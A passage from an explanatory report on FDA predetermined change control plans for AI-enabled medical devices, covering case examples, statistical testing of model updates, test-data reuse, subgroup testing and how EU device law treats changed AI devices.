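A maker may later want to change its plan by adding an update, loosening an acceptance criterion or using a different test. The FDA expects nearly all such changes to need a new submission, since they alter the conditions under which it agreed not to review future versions. A special 510(k) may be enough if established methods exist for evaluating the change. The FDA asks for a marked-up copy of the old plan where practicable and intends to concentrate on the differences.

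A device can have only one version of the plan in force at a time, and that plan applies to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must submit the changed device for review and include the plan again to keep using it. The submission also includes a summary of the updates already made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review those updates again, but it needs the summary to understand how the current device performs.

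### Plans and predicates

Under section 515C, a company that uses another company's device with a plan as the predicate for its own 510(k) must compare its product with that device as it was before any changes under the plan. The FDA has reviewed evidence for that version. It has reviewed the methods for making later versions, but not the results, so it has not established how safe and effective each one is.

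Suppose the FDA clears a company's X-ray model with a sensitivity of 88%, and planned updates later raise the sensitivity to 93%. A competitor whose model has a sensitivity of 89% can compare it with the 88% version, even though hospitals now use a better one. The rule stops companies from relying on improvements the FDA has not checked, but it can also hold new products to an outdated standard.

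The updated version becomes eligible as a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later 510(k). Brown and Szewczyk advise makers to consider this when timing their next submission. In a 510(k), the FDA also counts the plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, so reviewers compare it, along with the rest of the product, with the predicate's technology.

### Telling users what has changed

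Under section 515C, the FDA may require labelling, which includes instructions as well as the product label, that people need to use the device safely as it changes. The FDA recommends stating that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know they may have to install updates that may alter its performance.

After each update, the maker should describe what it changed and how, the data it used, the supporting evidence and the device's current performance. It should also explain how users will hear about changes, for example through release notes or a version history. If a device must carry a unique device identifier, the code that distinguishes it from other devices, each new version or model needs a new one. The FDA advises makers not to describe planned updates in the labelling before releasing them. A device may be misbranded if its labelling claims an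 update that the maker has not made.

In the public summary of the FDA's decision, the maker should also outline the plan, including the planned updates, the tests and the performance each update must reach. The maker can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so outsiders may not learn exactly how it will retrain the model.

Users may need more than a list of changes. Intensive-care staff who are used to ignoring some alarms, for example, should know that the new version gives fewer false ones. An update can also cast doubt on past results, since the new model might detect a collapsed lung on an X-ray where the old one missed it. The FDA asks makers whether they will run stored patient data through the updated model, and whether they will tell users and patients if the results differ in a way that matters for care, but it does not require them to do either.

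## What authorised change control plans contain in practice

Most AI-enabled devices have no change control plan, but estimates of how many do vary. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for plans among 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 43, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Almarie and colleagues found 28 among the 168 devices they examined from 2024, including 15 in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. The consultancy Innolitics, in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations from April to June 2026.

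| Count | Period | AI-enabled devices with a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023–2025 | 43 of 794 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 28 of 168 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics, cited by IntuitionLabs | 2025 | not given | 10.2% |
| Innolitics | April–June 2026 | 12 of 86 | 14% |

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 that Almarie and colleagues counted in radiology for 2024 alone.

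Errors in the FDA's records probably explain part of the disagreement. The agency's online *510(k) Premarket Notification* database has a field showing whether a device has an authorised plan. The entry for Cardiac Guidance, a heart-ultrasound program cleared in January 2025, is "No", although the FDA's letter to the maker clears a plan. The radiology review found discrepancies between the database and the public summaries for 9 of its 34 devices.

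Dabek and colleagues also date the earliest plan in their set to the third quarter of 2023. Yet the FDA had authorised Caption Interpretation, which estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, in February of that year. The FDA created a new class of imaging software for it, and the definition of that class includes a change control plan. The FDA (2026) added the class to its regulations in June 2026. The 5.4% figure is therefore probably too low, and the true share for recent years may be closer to one in ten.

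The number of devices with authorised plans is rising quickly. Among devices with or without AI, Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reported roughly three dozen with plans in August 2024, and Medtech Insight's *Global Device Approvals, Weekly Snapshot* reported about 107 by mid-2025. The radiology review put the number at 170 by April 2026.

### Caption Guidance

Caption Guidance helps nurses and other staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It rates the image and shows the user how to move the probe. The FDA authorised the device and its change control plan through the De Novo pathway in February 2020, almost three years before Congress passed section 515C.

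The FDA described that first plan in two short paragraphs of its decision summary, which Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* reproduces. The plan allowed the maker, Caption Health, to improve its algorithms, but the FDA did not list the improvements. Caption Health would test them mainly without patients, adding only "limited, feasibility-level clinical testing" of whether the software still guided the probe correctly. The FDA said the plan contained acceptance criteria and statistical methods, but the agency published neither.

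In July 2020, Caption Health submitted identical software to the FDA with a revised plan, and the agency cleared the submission in 63 days. The new summary, also reproduced by Innolitics, states that the company must train, tune and lock every model before release, so the plan does not allow continuous learning. The summary still does not include a list of updates.

The second revision, for the product now called Cardiac Guidance, took 110 days and ended in clearance in January 2025. This time the summary released by the FDA (2025) lists five groups of updates:

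- retraining or modifying the core algorithms
- guiding users to additional views of the heart
- adjusting how the software applies the algorithms, such as their thresholds and refresh rate
- adding new kinds of guidance, for example on the patient's position or breathing
- supporting more ultrasound systems, including mobile ones, and changing the user interface.

For each of the five groups, Caption Health says it will repeat its technical checks and a test of the whole system. It will also test usability for three of them. The revised plan adds a separate protocol for testing updates with the device's intended users. Each update must meet "pre-defined acceptance criteria", but the company gives no figures for them.

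The original device's results are public. In the trial behind the 2020 authorisation, eight nurses used the software to scan patients, and cardiologists judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's left ventricle. Without the missing figures, an outsider can't tell how far below 98.8% an updated version could fall and still pass.

### MIM Contour ProtégéAI+

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the organs near a tumour so they can limit the radiation those organs receive. MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ draws these outlines on CT and MRI scans, and a trained professional checks and corrects them. The FDA cleared version 2.0 with a change control plan on 27 March 2026, and GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance on 4 June. The previous version had no plan.

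The maker, MIM Software, can add new models for CT or MRI scans and retrain models on better data or with designs that the FDA has already cleared. It can also build new models, or adapt existing CT models, for images from three named Elekta radiotherapy machines.

The summary published by the FDA (2026) includes actual pass marks. An outline of a new organ or other structure must pass at least two of three tests:

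1. The average distance between the model's outline and the reference outline must be under 3 mm.
2. The Dice score, which measures overlap, must exceed 0.5 for a small structure, 0.65 for a medium one or 0.8 for a large one. The score is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If each outline encloses 100 cubic centimetres and they share 80, the score is 0.8.
3. Users must rate the outline highly enough. MIM Software says only that it will use its "established" criterion, which for version 2.0 was an average of at least 3 out of 5.

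When MIM Software retrains a model, it must also show that the new outlines are non-inferior to those of the most recent release, meaning they are not worse on distance or overlap by more than a set margin. For structures it has already released, the company bases the minimum Dice score on past published results.

Because the rule is public, outsiders can see its weaknesses. Users rated version 2.0's outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, 2.6 on average. On the company's scale, 2 means the outline needs major edits, and 3 means it needs minor edits that take less time than starting again. The outline still qualified because it passed the other two tests, which for this version compared it with an older outlining method. A planned update could pass the same way despite a poor user rating.

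The summary does not specify the non-inferiority margin for future updates. The only comparison it mentions is with the latest release, whereas the FDA's guidance recommends comparison with the original device too. The fixed pass marks should limit how much performance a model can lose over several updates, but performance on a structure that starts well above them could get worse and still pass.

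MIM Software promises to contact customers by email or in person when an update is ready, and to send release notes describing the changes and any cautions. Each customer then decides whether to install the update, so two hospitals with the same product may use different models for years.

### Fibresolve

The most detailed public account of an update made under a plan is a journal article on Fibresolve, which analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease of unknown cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares the version that the FDA authorised in 2024 with its successor. Several of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

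The first version used only the CT scan. For the second, IMVARIA added a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version.

The plan required the new version to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, which the authors give as above 30% and above 80%, and to be non-inferior to the original within a margin of ten percentage points. The authors ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or three more correct results among patients with the disease, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, or three more among the others.

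The update passed easily, but these gains are small enough to be due to chance. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases, so the extra information did not help detect early disease, which is the hardest to find. The margin was also wide, allowing a ten-point loss. According to the paper, IMVARIA based it on the statistical uncertainty in the first version's results. That uncertainty is a reason to expect imprecise measurements, but it does not show that patients could safely bear such a loss.

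IMVARIA also reused data from the 300 patients in the study that supported the original authorisation. The comparison is fair because both versions were tested on the same cases, and the authors argue that reusing the data is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. But this test can't show how the new version performs on patients from other hospitals or on more recent cases.

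### Evidence that makers have used their plans

Fibresolve's maker has developed and tested an update under its plan, but the article does not give a release date or describe what users were told. Caption Health also used its plan to move its software to new hardware and optimise its algorithms without further submissions, according to the Digital Medicine Society's case study, *Caption Health's Regulatory Journey*. The case study gives no dates, version numbers or test results. The 2025 summary for Cardiac Guidance does not list any updates made under the earlier plans.

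This lack of evidence arises partly because the FDA's public databases record submissions, and an update made under an authorised plan doesn't need one. A maker can therefore release updates without any change to its device's public entry. Outsiders can't count the updates, find out how many failed their tests, or check whether hospitals received improvements sooner.

They also can't check whether makers kept their promises to inform users. Dabek and colleagues found that 74% of the public summaries described how the maker would inform users. Of those makers, 70% planned to change the labelling or instructions, 33% to show a notice in the software, 30% to contact users directly and 18% to issue release notes. Just over half planned to use at least two methods. Staff can easily miss a revised instruction manual, especially if they have used the product for years.

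### Why makers file a plan or do without one

Companies with change control plans say the plans save time and money. PathAI, which makes software for managing digital pathology images, said this to Medtech Insight, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that an improvement could previously take years to reach an authorised product. These companies have an interest in promoting their plans, but the saving is plausible. Innolitics calculated that the median traditional 510(k) for an AI-enabled device took 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026, so a maker that releases several planned updates could avoid a lot of waiting.

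The speed of the shorter special 510(k) may explain why many companies don't write a change control plan. In the same count, this route took a median of 29 days. Makers used it 12 times that quarter, including for changes to model outputs and patient populations. A company that expects to qualify for it may prefer to wait about a month for each update than to write a plan years ahead.

A plan also adds work to the first submission. ifeed (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that plans attract deficiency letters, in which the FDA asks a company to correct or complete its submission. It's unclear how much time this adds. Citeline reported little information on whether plans were delivering the promised efficiencies, so companies considering one have had little evidence to go on.

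The maker also has to predict what it will want to change. Caption Health had a plan from the start and still needed two more clearances to revise it. MIM Software named three Elekta machines, so it would probably need a new submission to support a fourth. An FDA plan doesn't bind other regulators, so a company that sells abroad and wants every customer to have the same version may still have to wait for the slowest authority.

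It isn't known which of these reasons matters most. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which makes it less likely that only experts can manage the process. They attribute the low numbers to "unidentified barriers". The FDA is still adding advice. In October 2026, its *CDRH New* (2026) listed hypothetical case examples of novel devices with plans.

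### Public summaries and trade secrets

The radiology review scored public summaries against eight items drawn from the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from zero to eight, with an average of five. None included measures for continuously monitoring the device or gave the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The review argues that the FDA should require standard reporting of such details before authorising a plan. Dabek and colleagues looked for four broader elements: a list of changes, a modification protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They found all four in 72% of cases.

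A plan may be sound even if its public summary is short. Caption Health's submission covered data sources, sample sizes and the separation of test data, which FDA reviewers could examine but the company did not describe in detail publicly. A hospital deciding whether to trust an update doesn't have the submission, so it has to rely on the summary and whatever the maker sends.

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. MIM Software's plan names the organs the company intends to add, and publishing that list would reveal its product schedule to competitors. IMVARIA treats its full model design and training procedure as proprietary, since a rival could copy them if they were published.

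Keeping acceptance criteria secret is harder to defend on these grounds. A rival learns little about how to build an outlining model from knowing that its outlines must be within 3 mm of the reference, and MIM Software published that figure. A company might still worry that a modest pass mark, such as Fibresolve's ten-point margin, would put off buyers, but a hospital could reasonably want that information before it installs the next version.

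## Testing an updated model before release

A hospital can't judge a pass mark such as Fibresolve's ten-point margin without knowing how the maker tested against it. A harmful update can pass a small test by luck, and a maker that runs enough tests will eventually get a lucky result. When the FDA authorises a change control plan, it relies on the plan's statistics to guard against both problems. The FDA asks makers how they will choose their sample size, statistical methods and acceptance criteria, but its guidance sets no figures for them.

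### What a non-inferiority test shows

Changing the score at which a model flags patients can raise the model's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) while lowering its specificity (the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged), or the reverse. The maker therefore needs to test both.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse than the old one by at least the margin. The update passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. Let *d* be the new version's measured sensitivity minus the old version's, *SE* the standard error of *d* (the typical size of its chance error), and *m* the margin. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, the update passes if

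*d* − 1.645 × *SE* > −*m*

An update whose true loss equals the margin then has about a 5% chance of passing, and a worse one has less.

Suppose the intensive-care software from the FDA's example has an original sensitivity of 90% and a margin of two percentage points, and the maker runs both versions on the same 1,000 unstable patients. The old version detects 900 of them and the new one 895, because the new one catches 25 that the old one missed and misses 30 that the old one caught. The measured loss is 0.5 points and the standard error is about 0.74 points, so the left side of the formula is about −1.7 points and the update passes. With 400 patients and the same percentages, the measured loss is still 0.5 points, but the left side is about −2.4 points and the update fails.

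A maker might instead release every update unless the test detects a significant loss. This is much weaker protection, because a small or noisy test rarely detects anything. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new model is truly 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10. A maker would release this model 56% of the time if it released unless it detected harm, and less than 0.1% of the time if it used a non-inferiority test.

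### How many patients a test needs

If the maker tests the two versions on separate groups of patients, and expects them to be equally good, it can estimate the number of diseased patients it needs in each group with this formula:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *m*²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.842 from 80% power, which means an update as good as the old version has an 80% chance of passing. At 90% sensitivity and a margin of 5 points, each group needs about 445 diseased patients. A margin of 2 points raises that to about 2,780, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

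With a margin of 10 points, the formula gives 112 diseased patients. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy*, a study of a shorter breast-imaging procedure, used the same sensitivity, margin, error rate and power, and also got 112 cancers. Its researchers expected 30% of their patients to have cancer, so they planned for 373 patients. If only 5% of patients had the disease, a maker would need to test 8,900 people to include 445 who had it. The maker can avoid this by adding known cases to its test set, but if those cases are more obvious than usual, the test will overstate sensitivity.

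The update must also pass on specificity. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* explains that the overall power is then the product of the power of the two tests. With 80% power for each, a version as good as the old one has a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the overall power to 80% requires about 89% for each test, which increases the number of diseased patients needed from 445 to about 600.

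### Testing both versions on the same patients

A maker can usually cut these numbers by running both versions on the same cases, which is easy with stored scans. Some patients are hard for any model and others are easy, and testing both versions on the same patients largely cancels out those differences. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a standard formula, in which the variance of the difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The covariance is large when the versions tend to be right and wrong about the same patients.

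If the two versions have equal sensitivity, the maker can replace the bracket in the sample-size formula with the share of diseased patients on whom the versions disagree. Suppose each version misses 10% of diseased patients, including 7% that both miss and 3% that the other catches. The versions then disagree on 6%, and the maker needs about 150 diseased patients for a 5-point margin or about 930 for a 2-point margin, testing each one with both versions. Fibresolve's maker had 83 patients with the disease, far too few for a 2-point margin, which helps to explain why it chose a 10-point margin.

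Only cases where the old and updated models disagree can reveal a difference in their accuracy. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, therefore runs both models on incoming cases and has experts supply the correct answer only where the outputs differ. In trials on replayed data, this required a median of 327 expert answers, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled cases regardless of disagreement. If the models almost never disagree, the maker may not need any expert answers, because accuracy can't fall by more than the rate of disagreement.

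Relying on the overall disagreement rate between two versions of a model is risky for rare diseases. Suppose the versions disagree on 10 of 1,000 patients, so overall accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. If 50 of the patients have the disease and all 10 disagreements are among them, sensitivity could fall by 20 percentage points. The maker would have to measure disagreement among diseased patients separately, which requires knowing which patients have the disease.

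### Losses that build up over several updates

A test that is sound for one update can still fail to protect patients over a series of updates. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 92%, the margin for acceptable loss is 2 points, and each of eight updates truly lowers sensitivity by 1 point. If the maker compares each version only with the last one, every loss is within the margin and all eight updates can pass. Sensitivity ends at 84%, so the model misses 160 of every 1,000 diseased patients instead of 80. If the maker also compared each version with the original, the second update would be at the margin, with about a 5% chance of passing, and the third would be beyond it.

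Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep", a term from drug trials in which each new drug is compared with the last one that passed. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several rules for approving updates automatically. An update counted as acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse in sensitivity or specificity and better in at least one.

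Some of their rules were simple: approve everything, test against the latest approved version, or test against the original. They also designed two rules that limit errors over time. The first controls the expected number of bad approvals, meaning approvals of a version that is not acceptable compared with every version approved before it. It works as follows:

1. When the maker proposes a version, it allocates part of a fixed error budget to testing it. In the simulations, the budget allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 periods.
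2. As results from new patients arrive, the maker compares the proposed version with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison that fails.
3. If the version passes every comparison, the maker releases it. Otherwise the maker can test it again as more results arrive, up to a time limit.
4. Once the tests are old enough to fall outside the window, the maker can spend their share of the budget on later versions.

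The second rule is more generous to a maker whose models improve, because it grants extra budget each time the maker shows that an approved version is superior to the previous benchmark.

In one simulation, the maker kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then repeatedly declined and recovered. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

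| Rule for approving updates | Steady decline | Alternating decline and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Limit bad approvals, with extra budget for improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Comparing an updated model only with the latest version failed badly during the steady decline, when patients would have been better off with no updates. Comparing it only with the original failed in the other simulation, because an update could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the weak starting model. The FDA advises making both comparisons, which guards against both failures.

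It does not fully protect past improvements, though. Suppose the original model has a sensitivity of 88%, an update raises it to 94%, and each later update lowers it by 1 point. With a 2-point margin, seven later updates could pass both comparisons and bring sensitivity down to 87%. Feng, Emerson and Simon prevent this by requiring a comparison with every approved version, including the best one.

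The stricter rules make patients wait longer for a good model. When the simulated maker retrained its model on a growing set of patients, most updates were real improvements. Final sensitivity was similar, at about 95% under the first error-limiting rule and 96% when the maker approved everything, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the error-limiting rule and 92.2% when everything was approved.

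These results also depend on new patients with known diagnoses (at least 200 in every period of the steady-decline simulation) and on a fairly stable population. When the ranking of the models kept changing over time, the first error-limiting rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for a model that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem, since drift is one of the main reasons to update a model. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules in between.

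### Why reused test data mislead

Collecting new test cases for every update is expensive, especially if several specialists must agree on each diagnosis. According to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, makers want to reuse their test sets, but a model can then become fitted to the test cases and score better on them than on new patients.

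Part of the danger comes from repeated testing. If a maker tests 20 independent candidates that should all fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, Zhang and colleagues found that a maker who released any candidate that passed would release a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3%.

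A maker can do more damage if it uses each test result to design the next candidate. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration with FDA scientists, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases. The starting model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer kept making changes in whichever direction had passed before. With no correction for reuse, the developer approved at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

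That developer was deliberately trying to exploit the test, but ordinary model selection causes a milder version of the problem. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied the simplest rule makers use: pick the best of several candidates on validation data and accept it if it beats the current model on the same data. Across five collections of real and synthetic tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates gave no improvement on data held out from the start. Among updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, between 38% and 64% gave no improvement. Apparent gains of more than 2 points were rarely false.

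Some evidence suggests that reusing a test set does less harm than theory predicts. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two public image collections that developers had reused for years. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one. The paper's explanation is that successive models make similar mistakes, so testing many of them does less harm than testing many independent candidates would. Retrained medical models are probably also similar, but their test sets often contain only a few hundred patients, and the FDA's research page shows substantially inflated scores on a relatively small test set.

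### Limiting what developers learn from a test

The most direct remedy is to sequester the test data, as the FDA expects under a change control plan. This works best for the first test, because developers learn something about the hidden cases from every score. A maker can replace some or all of the cases after each test, which also keeps the set representative of current patients, but this brings back the cost of collecting new cases.

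Another approach is to reveal less about the test results. Thresholdout, a system based on the reusable test set in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), adds random noise to the results so that developers can't easily fit a model to individual cases. The FDA reports that this reduces bias in the scores but makes them less certain. According to Feng, Pennello and colleagues, noise-based methods can need far more test cases than most medical developers have.

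The developer therefore learns only whether the update passed, but can still adapt by basing the next model on that result. There are two possible next models after one test and four after two, so a series of 15 tests could include any of 32,767 different tests (2¹⁵ − 1). A standard correction divides the error budget equally among all of them, leaving very little for each. The researchers' methods let the developer reuse the budget from tests that an update passes, and account for how similar the models are.

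The researchers' most powerful method also requires the developer to write down in advance how it would retrain the model if it never saw a test result. The closer the real updates are to that procedure, the less correction they need. A change control plan already contains a retraining procedure, so a developer could adopt this method without much extra paperwork. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, developers using this method had an average of 5.5 updates approved, compared with two under the standard correction, and their final models had an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.75. In an earlier simulation, both methods kept the risk of approving an unacceptable update within the chosen 10% limit.

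Sunaryono's method, BRIDGE, selects a single update from a fixed list. It divides the available cases into three parts, chooses a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third. It repeats this until each part has been used for testing, then accepts the update only if the lower confidence limit on its gain exceeds a set minimum. BRIDGE reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7% in every collection. On 12 clinical tasks the share fell from 20% to zero, but those tasks came from only six sources, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The method also doesn't stop a developer from studying the results and returning with new candidates.

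### Separating a better model from an easier test

Fresh test data avoid this problem but make scores harder to compare, as Burgon and colleagues found in their X-ray experiments. They propose three measurements. "Learning" is how much better the new model scores than the old one on the new cases. "Potential" is how much lower the old model scores on the new cases than on the old ones, which shows how much harder the new cases are. "Retention" is a weighted average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with the oldest counting least.

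Suppose the old model scored 0.85 on last year's cases but only 0.78 on this year's, and the new model scores 0.84 on this year's. The update recovered 0.06 of the 0.07 that the old model lost on this year's harder cases. Comparing only 0.85 with 0.84 would miss this gain and suggest that the update did slight harm. If the new model scored only 0.75 on last year's cases, its low retention would be a warning for any hospital whose patients still resemble last year's.

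These measurements help a maker diagnose what happened, but to decide whether to release the update, the maker must still judge how much retention to give up for how much learning. The FDA's research page lists that balance, and how much change is acceptable, among the gaps in current knowledge.

### Subgroups

An update can pass on average and still be worse for some patients, so the FDA asks makers which high-risk groups and types of scan they will test separately. Finding enough cases is difficult. If both versions are tested on the same patients and disagree on 6% of them, a maker using a 5-point margin needs about 150 diseased patients in each group, or about 750 for five groups.

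If an update must pass in all five groups, the error rate for each group does not have to be stricter than it would be for a single group. A version that harms one group would have to pass that group's test by chance, and the probability of that is still at most 5%. A maker that wants to claim an improvement in whichever group did best does need to correct for multiple testing, because any of the five groups could show an improvement by chance.

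But good updates will often fail. If an update has an 80% chance of passing in each of five separate groups, it has only a 33% chance of passing in all of them. To raise the overall chance to 80%, the maker would need about 270 diseased patients per group, or 1,350 altogether. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public set of digit images, they had too little data to show that any update was safe for every group, so they kept the old model every time, even when average accuracy had improved.

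A maker could set a wider margin for small groups, but that would allow larger drops in performance for the patients it knows least about. It could also test fewer groups, but it might then miss one that the update harms. More data would let makers avoid both risks, so they have reason to collect cases from under-represented patients well before they need them for a test.

### When the reference standard is wrong

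All these calculations treat the reference standard as the truth, but it is often the opinion of a few specialists. The FDA asks manufacturers how uncertain that standard is, and whether its errors are independent of the model's or tend to occur in the same patients.

A test can hide a real improvement when the old model and the specialists who label the test data miss the same patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, but the specialists recognise only 90 of them and label the other 910 patients healthy. The old model flags 81 of the 90 and none of the 10 that the specialists missed. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 81%. A new version flags the same 81 patients and eight of the 10 that the specialists missed. Its true sensitivity is 89%, but its measured sensitivity is still 90%, and the eight extra patients count as false alarms. Measured specificity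 falls by almost one percentage point, so this much better version could fail the test.

A maker can reduce such errors by using a stronger reference, such as a later biopsy, or more readers. But if it changes the reference between versions, it can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the reference unless it also rescores the old version.

Some developers now use a large language model to judge another model's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA extended its expectations about independent adjudicators to language models and asked how makers should evaluate an automated supervisor. Independence matters because even language models from different developers can share errors. One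 review covered 49 healthcare studies that used these judges. In 13 of the studies, no human expert checked the judges, and the others used a median of three experts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that if a judge selects an update under a change control plan, the maker should evaluate the update clinically by independent means.

### When stored cases are not enough

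Stored scans are a good test of a model that only reads scans, but a poorer test of a product whose benefit depends on how people respond to it. The FDA asks whether the maker needs a user to interact with the updated device in order to measure its performance or address a clinical risk. For example, the maker of Caption Guidance can use stored ultrasound images to check whether the software rates them correctly, but not whether a nurse who follows its new instructions will move the probe to the right place.

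If an update makes a surgical robot move differently, the robot will push on tissue differently and its camera will capture different images. Video recorded with the old version therefore can't show what would happen with the new one, so the maker has to run the new version on the hardware, in bench tests and perhaps on animals.

When an updated model needs a clinical trial, its maker may be able to reuse part of an earlier one. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing data from past participants for whom the old and new models give the same recommendation, since their outcomes should be the same under either model. The maker would then need new participants mainly for cases where the models differ. This is valid only if the patients, treatments and way of using the model are similar in both trials. If staff trust the updated model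 more than the old one, for example, they may use it differently even when its recommendations are the same.

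## How European law treats a changed AI device

A maker with an authorised US change control plan can release a listed update once it passes its tests. In the European Union, the same maker generally has to take the update to its notified body first, because EU device law has no procedure for authorising updates in advance. The EU's AI Act exempts some planned changes from a new assessment, but this doesn't remove the need for approval under device law. The Act's main duties for medical devices also don't apply until August 2028.

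### Which changes need a notified body's approval

Most makers certify their devices under Annex IX of the EU device regulation. Under Section 4.10 of the annex, the notified body must approve any change that "could affect the safety and performance of the device" or the conditions for using it. The maker describes the planned change, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a complete new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

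As written, this test is stricter than the US test for 510(k) devices, which covers only changes that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness. It is closer to the US rule for premarket approval. Like both US rules, it covers changes that make a device better as well as those that make it worse.

But section 4.10 applies only to a device that has its own technical documentation certificate. Notified bodies issue these certificates for class III devices and most class IIb implants. For other devices in classes IIa and IIb, which probably include most diagnostic AI, the notified body certifies the maker's quality management system and examines the technical files of a sample of its products. The sample must include at least one device from each class IIa category and each class IIb generic group.

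Section 2.4 of the annex requires these makers to tell the notified body about any plan for substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers. A maker that retrains its X-ray model still has the same quality system and the same range of devices, so section 2.4, read literally, might not apply to the update.

Contracts between makers and notified bodies close much of this gap. Annex VII requires each notified body to have contracts under which makers submit certain planned changes for prior approval, including changes to a device's approved design, its intended use and the claims made for it. Each notified body must also have a way of checking how significant a change is, but the regulation does not prescribe one. Whether a retrained model needs approval can therefore depend partly on which notified body the maker uses.

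### Older devices that change

Many devices still on sale in Europe entered the market under the directives that the regulation replaced. Article 120 lets makers keep selling them until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class, if they meet several conditions. One condition is that the design and intended purpose do not change significantly. This condition matters for software because the old directives let makers place much of it in class I and declare conformity themselves, while the regulation moved most diagnostic software into higher classes.

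A significant change has harsher consequences for an older device than for one certified under the regulation. A notified body can approve a change to a certified device, but it can't issue a new or supplementary certificate under the old directives. The maker of an older device therefore has to get the changed version certified under the regulation before selling it. For software that was in class I, this certification may be the first review by an outside body.

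The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities, explains which changes count as significant in its guidance MDCG 2020-3. The examples for software include changing an algorithm, adding a diagnostic feature and replacing a user's input with a closed-loop algorithm. Changes that are generally not significant include fixing a bug that poses no safety risk, narrowing the intended purpose and making a correction that a national authority has accepted. The argument that retraining changes only a model's weights, not its algorithm, looks weak because a retrained model can give a different answer for the same scan.

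The guidance applies only to the transition from the old directives. A maker that used it for a class III device certified under the regulation could wrongly decide that a change didn't need approval, because section 4.10 has a lower threshold for requiring it.

### Notified bodies and continuously learning models

The EU device regulation does not prohibit continuously learning models. But it requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and the notified body assesses the device described in the maker's technical documentation. If the model later retrains itself, that description may no longer be accurate.

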